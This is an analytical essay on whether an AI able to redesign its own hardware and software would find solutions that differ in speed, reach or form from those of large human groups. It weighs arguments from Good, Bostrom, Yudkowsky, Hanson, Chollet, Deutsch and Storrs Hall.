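# Would an intelligence that redesigns its own hardware find different kinds of solutions from human groups?

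## The claim and the terms it uses

Human brains have changed little in about fifty thousand years. In that time people have gone from stone tools to particle accelerators, and better brains contributed almost nothing to that progress. People wrote things down, taught their children, built instruments and learned to work in larger groups, so each generation started with the knowledge and infrastructure that earlier ones had left. This is a kind of self-improvement that leaves the brain itself largely unchanged.

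A long-standing claim in AI forecasting holds that the brains people are born with have limited all human progress to date, and that an intelligence able to redesign its own hardware would escape this limit. In its stronger version, such an intelligence would not only progress faster than people but also find different kinds of solutions from human groups, however large and well organised. Some versions add that human progress will reach a ceiling if people never learn to modify their brains, because new discoveries will eventually require more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime.

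In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. This premise alone supports only a claim about speed. Bostrom also suggested that machines might have better architectures and learning algorithms, and that these "qualitative" advantages, though harder to predict, could matter more than processing power and memory. This second claim is more ambitious, but it appears only a few paragraphs from the first, and readers can easily mistake support for one as support for the other.

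### What "hardware" means here

In this debate, "hardware" means everything in an AI that does the thinking: its code, its architecture (how its parts connect), its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its chips. The term is this broad because nobody can cleanly separate the machinery from the program in a brain. *Substrate* is the general word for all of this, in both brains and machines. A *substrate-level change* alters the thinker itself, rather than what it knows, what tools it uses or how it works with others.

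Hardware may matter less to this question than software, because a faster chip running the same program gives the same answers sooner, while an edit to the program can change the answers. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists the advantages he gives for digital minds under both headings. The hardware advantages include components ten million times faster than neurons, and room for many more of them than a skull can hold. The software advantages are that engineers can easily edit a digital mind, copy it, and give it dedicated modules for tasks that people must handle by slow general reasoning. One participant in the discussion under the guide gave the example of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a mental module that would model the behaviour of computer code as effortlessly as the human visual system interprets a scene.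 A programmer with such a module would notice errors that human programmers have to search for.

The boundary is somewhat blurred. Bostrom counts education and infant nutrition among the ways to enhance a biological brain, alongside drugs and genetic engineering, and lists notepads and spreadsheets separately as external aids. Nutrition plausibly alters the thinker. Education does too, in the sense that all learning rewires synapses, but a theory of human progress that counted every lesson as a redesign of the brain could not distinguish redesign from ordinary learning.

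### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

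Forecasters now call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system's improvements increase its ability to make further improvements. Good compares the machine with one clever person, though, and a machine could outdo every individual alive without doing anything beyond the reach of a large research institute. His conclusion also concerns how far ahead the machines get, and leaves open whether their solutions would be of a different kind. Vernor Vinge came closer to this stronger claim in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

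Another gap is that Good's reasoning doesn't depend on the designer being software. Companies and universities surpass individuals at many intellectual tasks, including designing better organisations, yet no company has undergone an intelligence explosion. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* made this point, adding that anyone who expects an explosion from AI but not from organisations needs to explain the difference. The claim about substrates offers one explanation, which is that a firm can retrain, replace or rearrange its staff but cannot rebuild their brains.

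### Three channels of improvement

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for that difference. This Google DeepMind report is about how AI might develop from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. It describes three mechanisms by which AI systems could improve recursively and matches each to a process in human evolution.

The *genetic* channel works through code and blueprints, including chip designs. Its human counterpart is DNA. Changes to the code or blueprints affect how intelligent a design could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and how efficiently it turns data and computing power into ability.

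The *memetic* channel works through any stored product of thought that an agent can reuse to save itself or others later effort, such as papers, proofs, software tools, simulators, and an AI's own notes and reasoning. Its human counterpart is culture. In the *cooperative* channel, the gain comes from division of labour. Specialists use resources more efficiently, and the savings support a larger group with room for more specialists. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from culture by arguing that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had every relevant book.

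Human beings have relied on the second and third channels because the first, the genetic channel, is so slow for them. AI systems have rapid and fine-grained access to their own designs, so Genewein and colleagues think that genetic improvement could play a much larger part for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared. The stronger claim examined here is that the genetic channel leads to solutions that the other two do not. The scheme does not imply this, because all three channels raise what a system can do, and an improvement in one might well substitute for an improvement in another.

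AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and training on the results. Genewein and colleagues place it in the memetic channel, although it looks like an intelligence rebuilding itself, because its "genetic" setup stayed fixed while it learned. Its weights changed, and they are literally part of the substrate, but a child's synapses also change when she learns chess. Changes to code, architecture or chips therefore test the claim more directly than results from systems that only retrain their weights.

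### Three ways to exceed human intelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

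The last definition uses the word it is meant to explain. Bostrom clarifies it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, and between people who have a particular cognitive capacity and people who lack it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed. In a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the reading group, he noted that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person compares to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

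One can also doubt whether quality is anything more than a great deal of speed, since a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation. A reply in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* argues that speed gains are smooth across tasks, while quality gains can be sudden and limited to particular tasks. One example is the problem of splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the halves. A computer that is ten per cent faster makes every attempt at the problem ten per cent faster. An algorithm that guarantees a closer approximation can sharply reduce the time needed to find a split within, say, 15 per cent of the best possible one, while hardly affecting other tasks.

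Speed and quality are different, but that does not settle whether enough speed could make up for missing quality. Another participant observed that a better search algorithm is, strictly speaking, a gain in speed, but that its effects on a search through designs or theorems might be indistinguishable from those of a gain in quality.

Unlike Good's scheme, Bostrom's also includes groups in the comparison. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of general AI, Bostrom's unit of comparison includes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. By that measure humanity is already a powerful collective intelligence, and the question becomes whether a quality superintelligence could do things that this collective cannot.

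Bostrom's distinction between the direct and indirect reach of a superintelligence is essential to the claim. Each of his three forms of superintelligence suits different tasks, and the tasks a form can do as it stands make up its *direct reach*. Each form could also, in time, create the other two. Its *indirect reach* includes whatever it could do after creating them, and Bostrom concludes that all three forms have the same indirect reach.

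If he is right, the claim is false when it refers to indirect reach. Human groups design AI systems, so human culture already extends into the genetic channel, though for machines and not for people. If those groups one day build a quality superintelligence, its discoveries would be within their indirect reach. The claim can only be interesting if it refers to direct reach, meaning what people can find with the brains they have, before they build a better thinker.

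### Three readings of "different solutions"

With these terms in place, the claim divides into three.

- *The same solutions, sooner.* The redesigned intelligence finds what human groups would have found anyway, in less time.
- *A difference in reach.* It finds a solution that human groups could not find with any feasible numbers and time.
- *A difference in form.* Its solution rests on ideas or structures unlike those people produce, whether or not people could have reached it.

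On the first reading, the intelligence and human groups would eventually find the same solutions, but at different times. That difference in timing could still have enormous consequences for the world. Only differences in reach or form are differences in kind. A difference in reach means that one finds solutions the other never would, while a difference in form concerns what the solutions are like.

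A solution can also differ in form alone or in reach alone. A circuit that a patient team could have stumbled on might still baffle every engineer who inspects it, which would make it different only in form. A proof would differ only in reach if it used familiar steps but was so long, with so many interlocking parts, that no group could have put it together.

For form, Genewein and colleagues borrow a scale from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing conceptual space, such as a new move in a known game, and transformative creativity makes a new conceptual space. They suggest that the third may be the hallmark of superintelligence, and cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposes testing whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could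 come up with general relativity. This is a good test of transformative creativity, but it cannot show a difference in reach, because a human has already come up with general relativity.

Theory gives no firm expectation about the form solutions would take. The report mentions N. Lawrence's argument that people communicate through a narrow channel and so have to form deep models and coarse abstractions, while machines that exchange data at high bandwidth may form very different ones, or none. If so, strange solutions should be common. The report also describes co-author Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to venture beyond them. Such a system could surpass every human expert through speed and memory alone and still think in human terms.

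### A yardstick for reach

"Any feasible numbers and time" is too loose to test. Genewein and colleagues set a firmer standard in their working description of superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural resources of 2010. Each group is roughly the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They assume the group achieves the best result that people recruited from the whole human population could, whether through an optimally sized team or one outstanding individual, so outperforming a badly managed group would not be enough.

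The date matters because people with unlimited time and technology could solve any problem a superintelligence can, by building one first. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years from a 2010 starting point would not be enough to do that, so the yardstick measures only what people could solve without a superintelligence.

This definition needs some adjustment to fit the present question. Genewein and colleagues want superiority on virtually all tasks because they are describing a *general* superintelligence, but a single solution that the group could not reach would establish a difference in reach. They also expect the system to be at least ten times faster, which has no bearing on reach.

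More awkwardly, a mind could pass the test through speed alone. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years. At a million times human speed, the figure Bostrom gives for artificial neurons, one mind of ordinary quality would do that much thinking in under four months, with no time lost to coordination. If it then beat the group, that would count as a difference in reach under the test, but it would be little evidence that redesigning the thinker had mattered. To credit the redesign, one would have to compare the new system with a sped-up or multiplied version of the old one.

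The test would require hiring thirty thousand experts for a decade, and Genewein and colleagues accept that their description would make a completely impractical benchmark. There are rough historical versions of it, however. When an AI solves a famous open problem that a research field has failed to solve for decades, the solution may reflect a difference in reach. It doesn't establish one, because few problems have ever had tens of thousands of people working on them in concert, and a field that failed for thirty years may have been one good idea away from a solution.

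## The argument from a thinker that has never been redesigned

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post arguing that an intelligence able to redesign itself would break with everything that came before it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post along with his long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. In the argument, Yudkowsky treats all progress as a kind of search.

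1. Intelligence is the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If someone took a car apart and put the pieces together at random, the result would almost certainly not even roll. Working cars are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and engineers can find them. Natural selection also finds rare, working designs, so it counts as a search in this sense, although nobody designed it.
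2. The process that searches is separate from the things it finds. Natural selection produced cats, and a cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the procedure of mutating, recombining and reproducing that led to it. Yudkowsky calls the products the "object level" and the procedure the "meta level".
3. Until now the searcher has stayed almost the same while its products improved. New genes open the way for other new genes, but they rarely alter how natural selection works. Discoveries lead to further discoveries in the same way, yet scientists make them with the same brain regions as the first farmers. In both cases the searcher is a *protected level*, which does the searching and which the results of the search do not change.
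4. The few exceptions had large effects. Sexual recombination changed natural selection itself, and writing and science changed how people think. All of these are simple compared with a cat or a brain, but Yudkowsky thinks that they mark off the main epochs of life and of human history.
5. An AI that fully understood its own code and could rewrite it would have no protected searcher. The machine's basic instructions and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they do none of the searching.
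6. Past trends are therefore a poor guide to what such an AI would do. They all come from searchers of roughly constant power, and this searcher's power would change as it worked.

Yudkowsky added the condition that the AI must already be good enough at design to improve itself. A weak program would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from permission to rewrite its brain. He also said that the reasoning was by analogy and suited at best to qualitative predictions.

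### Weak and strong self-improvement

This argument rests on a distinction that Yudkowsky drew before the post, in a 2002 paper on the structure of general intelligence. He called a process *weakly self-improving* if a searcher of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing stock of content whose items help one another develop. His examples were human culture and human evolution. A process is *strongly self-improving* if improvements to the content directly make the searcher more intelligent.

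By this standard anything that learns by fixed rules improves itself only weakly, including AlphaZero, whose self-play Genewein and colleagues classed as memetic.

Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, saw no real difference between strong and weak self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2006) defended the distinction in a mailing-list reply, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, though he now said only that it should be possible to build some minds that improve themselves strongly.

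Baum argued that the top level of an intelligent system may contain almost no knowledge. Like an auctioneer, it could just pick the highest bid from competing modules. Engineers could leave that level unchanged forever and still make the system as intelligent as they liked by improving the modules beneath it. Yudkowsky thought this irrelevant, because an AI can apply its whole intelligence to improving the whole of itself, whichever part contributes most to its intelligence. That is a fair defence of self-improvement, but it doesn't refute Baum's point, because a protected level holds a search back only if it does work that needs improving.

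Baum also argued that culture changes thought itself. People may have built up much of their ability to model other minds over generations, partly through bedtime stories and fiction. They also invented the axiomatic method, which they pass on through language and which improves their reasoning. Yudkowsky granted that much of human mental software could be cultural, but replied that cultural instructions work like levers on an enormously complex machine that people did not build. The advice to try to falsify one's theories can help a scientist, but it does nothing when carved on a rock. Early AI programmers wrote down their own rules for doing science, but this did not make the resulting programs scientists.

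Yudkowsky's general rule was "The further down you reach, the more power." His examples were that people can't think their way to neurons that run at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, or to a hundred times as much brain. These are gains in speed and capacity, which he called "just hardware". He inferred that equally large improvements are available in the brain's firmware, meaning its built-in algorithms, because evolution produced the firmware as well as the hardware. This inference is plausible, and it matters more than the hardware examples to whether a redesigned mind would find different kinds of solutions. But he offered it only as "a good bet", and gave no example of something a mind with better firmware could find and people could not.

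### Hanson's test against history

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson set out to check the theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the searcher matter most, new kinds of searchers should have brought the largest jumps in growth, improvements to existing searchers smaller ones, and ordinary innovations the smallest.

Hanson found little sign of this pattern. The fossil record has five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago: the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single-celled organisms with nuclei, sexual reproduction and multicellular animals. He counted perhaps two that improved how evolution searches, and none that introduced a new searcher. He conceded that the record is too poor to expect a close match. The human data are better. In them, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, although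 only the first involved a new kind of searcher.

Hanson also did not think that the accelerations had the causes Yudkowsky's account suggests. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. He attributed farming to accumulated know-how about plants and animals. He guessed that industry grew out of networks of specialists, which became possible once the economy was large and dense enough. On this view, people have been raising their collective ability through culture and organisation, and have gained as much from that as from any change to the thinker itself.

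Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed an innovation's impact is proportional to its depth. Changes to the searcher are rare, so most of the record depends on how many good options lie close to those already found. Multicellular animals opened up a vast new region of possible designs while natural selection worked as before. Even exponential growth needs no change in the searcher, provided that each discovery brings more discoveries within reach. He argued that changes to the searcher are rare because natural selection cannot favour a change for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. The change has to bring an advantage within a generation or two. He held that self-redesign would add a further feedback loop to a process that already accelerates without it.

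A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* suggested that the effects of deep changes should also appear late. Improving the searcher changes how quickly progress speeds up, so it need not produce an immediate jump.

These replies make Yudkowsky's theory hard to test. If shallow innovations can have enormous effects and deep ones can take a long time to show theirs, history can provide little evidence for or against it. The boundary between levels is also unclear. Yudkowsky thought it a matter of taste whether the first cells had changed the searcher, and he joked about DNA that his abstractions were "already breaking down". Hanson accepted that deeper innovations are probably stronger, other things being equal. But he didn't think this implied a dramatic transition, because a mind that can rewrite itself won't necessarily have the wisdom to do it well.

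Hanson's other argument was about tools. He imagined UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community before they work well, and asked why a single AI's tools should be an exception.

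Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource or a change in its own structure. Engelbart's engineers got better screens and pointing devices but kept the same brains. The case shows that a feedback loop through tools can be weak, but it gives no evidence of how strong a loop through the thinker would be, because nobody on the team could redesign their own brain.

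Hanson also doubted that architecture was what held AI back. Douglas Lenat, who created an early self-modifying program called Eurisko, came to believe that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and he went on to run Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly everything in Cyc as "fake knowledge", because the program could do very little with it once someone replaced the English names with random symbols. Language models have since absorbed far more from text than Cyc's staff could ever type. Knowledge did matter enormously, as Lenat believed, but machines had to get it in another way, as Yudkowsky argued.

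### Civilisation as the thinker

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more thorough case against the importance of brains in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, and that individual brains are modules within it. He also argued that civilisation already improves itself without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky responded almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

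Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no method beats chance on average across all possible problems, and concluded that human intelligence must be specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replied that most of the worlds in that average have no patterns. In a world with patterns, some methods work in more situations than others.

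His example was Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads. With 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. The rule can learn any bias, so it is more general than a program that always outputs 0.73. But it only counts heads and tails and ignores their order. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's prediction approaches one third for every toss, while a person soon predicts each toss almost perfectly.

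Chollet also argued that if brains were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would be solving problems previously thought unsolvable and taking over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too alike for this comparison to show much. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to refine the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and Einstein's brain was a slightly better copy of the standard design. This removes Chollet's evidence against large gains from redesign but gives no evidence that such gains exist.

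Chollet's claim about civilisation led him to predict that no single AI would be able to create a better one, any more than a single person can, because creating a superhuman AI takes billions of people and centuries of accumulated work. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has, which game-playing programs had already refuted. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. He blamed the crowd's defeat on the narrow bandwidth of human speech. The game is good evidence that groups can waste much of their members' ability, but it is no evidence that the substrate matters, because Kasparov had a human brain too.

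Finally, Chollet pointed out that many systems feed on their own output, as when manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots or money makes more money, but that another part of the system eventually becomes a bottleneck. He judged that science, the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, makes only linear progress. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops differ vastly in speed, and that some are as fast as a nuclear explosion. He broadly agreed about science's recent record, but blamed human bureaucracies and expected a unified AI to avoid the problem. He also guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress fiftyfold, even if they could run no new physics or biology experiments. If he is right, this would contradict Chollet's assertion that brains were never a significant bottleneck, but it concerns only the speed of progress.

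The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two on his blog. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains how individuals come to shape history. But he thought that science does accelerate, because its results help produce more science. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and engineers use quantum physics to build computers. He expected this to continue through better tools and understanding. If he is right, progress can accelerate without anyone redesigning the thinker.

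### From a different process to different solutions

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about whether an intelligence explosion is impossible. But an explosion, as in Good's version, is a matter of pace and scale, and the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, also defines it that way. Yudkowsky forecasts that a capable process applied to itself will either stall or explode, according to the summary in LessWrong's rerun of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Neither the definition nor the forecast covers what kind of solutions would result.

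The 2008 argument establishes a difference in process, since only one of the two searchers can change itself. It establishes a difference in reach only if some solutions lie beyond any search by human brains, whatever those brains learn, build or organise, and a redesigned searcher could find them. Yudkowsky pictured past progress as a series of leaps between islands, where good islands tend to be near better ones and the jumper's legs never change. If short jumps can reach every island, longer legs only save time, so a difference in reach requires at least one gap too wide for human legs. A difference in form doesn't require such a gap, since a changed searcher might take another route and settle on other islands.

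Some support comes from comparing natural selection with human engineering. As MIRI notes in its reply, no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads to them. More time and larger populations would help little as long as each step had to be useful on its own. Engineers can work through stages that are useless on their own, which has let them directly reach solutions, such as cars, that natural selection could not.

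The comparison has limits. People can already plan through intermediate stages that are useless on their own, so a redesigned mind would have to overcome some other restriction, and nobody has shown that human brains have one that culture cannot get around. Natural selection was never redesigned either, yet it produced the brains that design cars. A searcher that never changes can evidently produce a better one, as people are doing when they build AI.

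Laplace's rule is a clearer example. A million copies of it could pool every toss ever recorded and still not detect patterns in the order of the tosses, because the rule has no way to represent order. More copies and more time therefore cannot replace redesign when the searcher is this rigid. But people are less rigid, since they invent new ways to represent problems, including Laplace's rule.

Murray Shanahan argues in *Satori Before Singularity* that human cognitive architecture has one such restriction, a built-in commitment to a division between subject and object, and that an AI without our biological heritage could overcome it. This commitment might separate human thinking from other kinds, but it is much less clear which problem in mathematics or engineering would become solvable without it. *Satori* is a Zen term for an awakening that people are supposed to attain, so culture may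 be able to loosen the commitment too.

Yudkowsky's own example of an incomprehensible solution counts against the premise. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for a modern air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He calls such strategies "magic" from the older point of view. People in 1517 had the same brains as people today, so the gap came from five centuries of culture, and a physics lesson would have closed it. A solution that baffles everyone who first sees it may therefore come from a thinker that merely knows more. Yudkowsky regards the gap between humans and chimpanzees as similar but much larger, and their brains do differ.

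### More knowledge than a lifetime can hold

The entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that the length of a human life limits what unmodified brains can discover, because people learn at a limited rate and each generation adds to what the next must learn before it can find anything new.

Unlike most limits on human thinking, this one gets worse as culture grows. Chollet noted that researchers now train for longer and work in narrower fields, which could be early signs of it. He saw this as a reason to expect that science would not accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should infer the limits of all possible minds from "squishy little brains yelling at each other", which have to start from scratch in every generation.

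Narrower fields are also the obvious remedy. Suppose a discovery requires an amount of knowledge *K*, and one person can learn at most *L* and still have time to use it. If *K* is greater than *L*, nobody can make the discovery alone, but a team can if the knowledge divides into parts smaller than *L* and each member needs to know only a little about the others' parts. Large engineering projects already work this way, and no one person knows how to make every component of an airliner. *K* can also shrink. Students learn in a term what mathematicians took generations to work out, and a biologist can use a microscope without being able to build one.

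Specialisation has drawbacks that slow progress without stopping it. Larger teams spend more of their time coordinating, and a problem may go unsolved because nobody realises which two specialists ought to meet. A true ceiling would require discoveries that must be put together in a single mind and that need more than *L* even after every simplification. One candidate is a connection between two fields that each take a lifetime to master, which only someone who had fully mastered both could notice. The entry gives no example of such a discovery and no estimate of how close the ceiling might be.

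Even if there is a ceiling, a thinker could get past it without redesigning itself. People who lived for three hundred years could learn more with the brains they have. An AI with a fixed design and a large memory could keep learning indefinitely, and each copy of it would start with everything the original knew. The lifetime argument therefore mainly supports longer lives, larger memories and knowledge that can be copied. It supports redesign only for discoveries that neither a well-organised team of specialists nor an unmodified mind with unlimited time to study could make.

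## Whether enough people with enough time could find any solution

One argument against a difference is that people could, in principle, find every solution that such an intelligence could. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a clerk doing calculations by hand, and proved that one *universal* machine can imitate any other such machine, given a description of its rules. Most computer scientists accept that no physical device can compute anything that Turing's machine cannot. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the machine's rules too, so if an AI is a program, a patient enough person could carry out every step of its thinking and write down the same answers.

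That person would need to have the program first. Turing's proof is about following instructions, so it doesn't address the claim about what redesigned minds could find. But the objection can be extended to cover finding solutions. Someone could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof of a given theorem. If a proof exists, it will turn up eventually. The same method finds any blueprint or program that people can recognise as good when they see it. In principle, then, people could find any proof that a machine could. However, a very simple computer program could carry out the same search, so this version of the objection has little to do with human intelligence.

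### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which does not depend on blind search. He thinks that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Brains are universal computers, so any program that amounts to understanding something could run on a brain with enough time and memory, and people can add to both with notebooks and computers. On this view, a machine could have more speed and memory than people, but no further abilities. Deutsch compares the belief that parts of the world lie beyond human explanation to belief in the supernatural.

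He also holds that systems become universal in a jump. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express any number, and no better notation could express more. If the ability to create explanations is like this, the step from apes to humans went from a limited system to an unlimited one. That could not happen again, so Bostrom's analogy between that step and a future step to quality superintelligence would fail.

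The argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding something. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Searle was arguing against the idea that programs can understand, but his example also applies to people who work through an AI's program by hand. They would get its answers without necessarily learning why the answers are right. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had defined computation exactly. Nobody has defined explanation well enough to prove the corresponding result for people.

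Understanding an explanation is also easier than finding it. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, and few of them would have discovered it. Deutsch thinks people can both understand any explanation and create it through guesswork and criticism, but he sets no limit on how long this might take. People might be able to understand every explanation a machine could show them and still never find some of them on their own.

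### Storrs Hall's analysis

The computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of ability above which a learner can go on improving itself without limit. He called this level universality, by analogy with Turing's machine. It is a more demanding standard than human-level AI, because people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without either being able to go further. Hall also distinguished universality from speed. A human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but its ability to learn might have the same ceiling.

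Hall found three main arguments against universality. First, all known animals have a clear limit on what they can learn, and human learning goes through programmed phases before it stabilizes. Second, in decades of attempts to build self-improving programs, including Lenat's Eurisko, the programs had eventually stopped improving. Third, any learner needs built-in assumptions, called its *inductive bias*, to learn at a useful speed, but stronger assumptions make it less general. The evidence from failed programs is weaker now that language models learn nearly every subject people write about. The argument from inductive bias still applies to both language models and people.

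On the other side, Hall cited Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that will find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it seems possible to keep improving the approximations. He also observed that people cannot visualise four-dimensional objects but can represent them in other ways, predict their properties and become more comfortable with them through practice.

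Hall found an argument about the scientific community most compelling. Individuals have slow and limited memories, grow old, and can spend a whole career on the wrong approach. A community outlives its members and contains people with different biases, so eventually somebody's assumptions fit the problem. Hall saw no upper bound on what science could learn. He concluded that a community of scientists is universal even if the average person falls just short, and that machines will therefore differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

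The absence of a visible bound is weak evidence that none exists, because science would look the same to us if the bound were still far away. Hall's own remarks about genius also count against his conclusion. He wrote that people such as Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people could not, however long they took. He wondered whether a sped-up AI of average intelligence would merely get a lot of work done, while one of exceptional intelligence would improve itself exponentially. If that is right, speed does not make up for every difference in quality even among humans, and a community can solve certain problems only because it includes certain people. Human brains vary within a narrow range, and Hall gives no reason to think this range includes every kind of thinker a problem might require.

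### Feasible numbers and time

Hall's conclusion holds "given world enough and time". A person doing one step per second without stopping would need about 32 million years to finish a computation of 10<sup>15</sup> steps. If the work divided perfectly, the world's eight billion people could finish it in about 35 hours. But if every step needed the result of the one before, eight billion people would take as long as one. A processor that does a billion steps per second, one after another, would finish in under twelve days.

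Most tasks fall between these extremes. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a task that cannot be divided soon dominates the time it takes. In the usual statement of Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of the work can be shared equally among *N* workers, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

If nine tenths of a job can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one. A million workers finish it 9.9999 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it ten times as fast. A job that would take one person a century would take a million people just over ten years.

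The law assumes that workers can coordinate without losing efficiency, so it overestimates large groups in that respect. Growth models include a separate penalty for research done in parallel. The law also underestimates large groups in another respect, because people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the divisible part is larger, as the computer scientist John Gustafson noted in 1988. A large research community can likewise try many more approaches, even if it cannot follow any one of them faster. Nobody knows what fraction of a typical discovery is sequential. A mathematician may need one result before starting on the next, but a colleague can often assume that the first result is true and work ahead.

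In the worked example, a group of people with an ordinary desktop computer could run the 10<sup>15</sup> steps as quickly as an AI could on the same machine. Long calculations are an obstacle only when nobody can write down the procedure, as with choosing a promising approach or noticing that two problems are alike. People must do this thinking at the speed of neurons, so a machine could have an advantage in direct reach through speed alone.

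Searching exhaustively for proofs is far less feasible than the calculation. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10<sup>1699</sup> strings that are 1,000 symbols long, and nobody discovers proofs by going through them in order. Both people and machines need some way of choosing where to look, and a better one can save more time than any plausible increase in speed. The universality argument therefore allows two minds that can compute exactly the same things to differ greatly in what they can find in practice.

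### Whether ideas must meet in one mind

If quality is more than speed, one candidate is the number of ideas a mind can consider together. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold only about four items in working memory. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems could have a far larger working memory and read and write to it much faster. A notebook partly makes up for the difference because it can store any number of items, but its owner can still think about only a few at once and has to know which pages to open.

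A rough calculation shows when this might matter. Imagine a field with 10,000 known facts and a discovery that is obvious to anyone who considers the right two together. Checking all of the roughly 50 million pairs at a minute each would take 95 person-years, which is easy for a research field. If the discovery needs three facts, there are about 170 billion combinations, and checking them would take roughly 317,000 person-years, about as much work as thirty thousand experts could do in a decade. With four facts, it would take nearly 800 million person-years.

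Real researchers instead rule out most combinations without checking them, and they build up to an idea in stages. If two of the four facts already suggest something interesting, someone can publish that, and someone else can add the third. People also compress what they know. A student who has learned the concept of a derivative can use it as a single item without thinking through the reasoning behind it. As in Hall's example of four-dimensional objects, a good representation can also replace an ability that the brain lacks.

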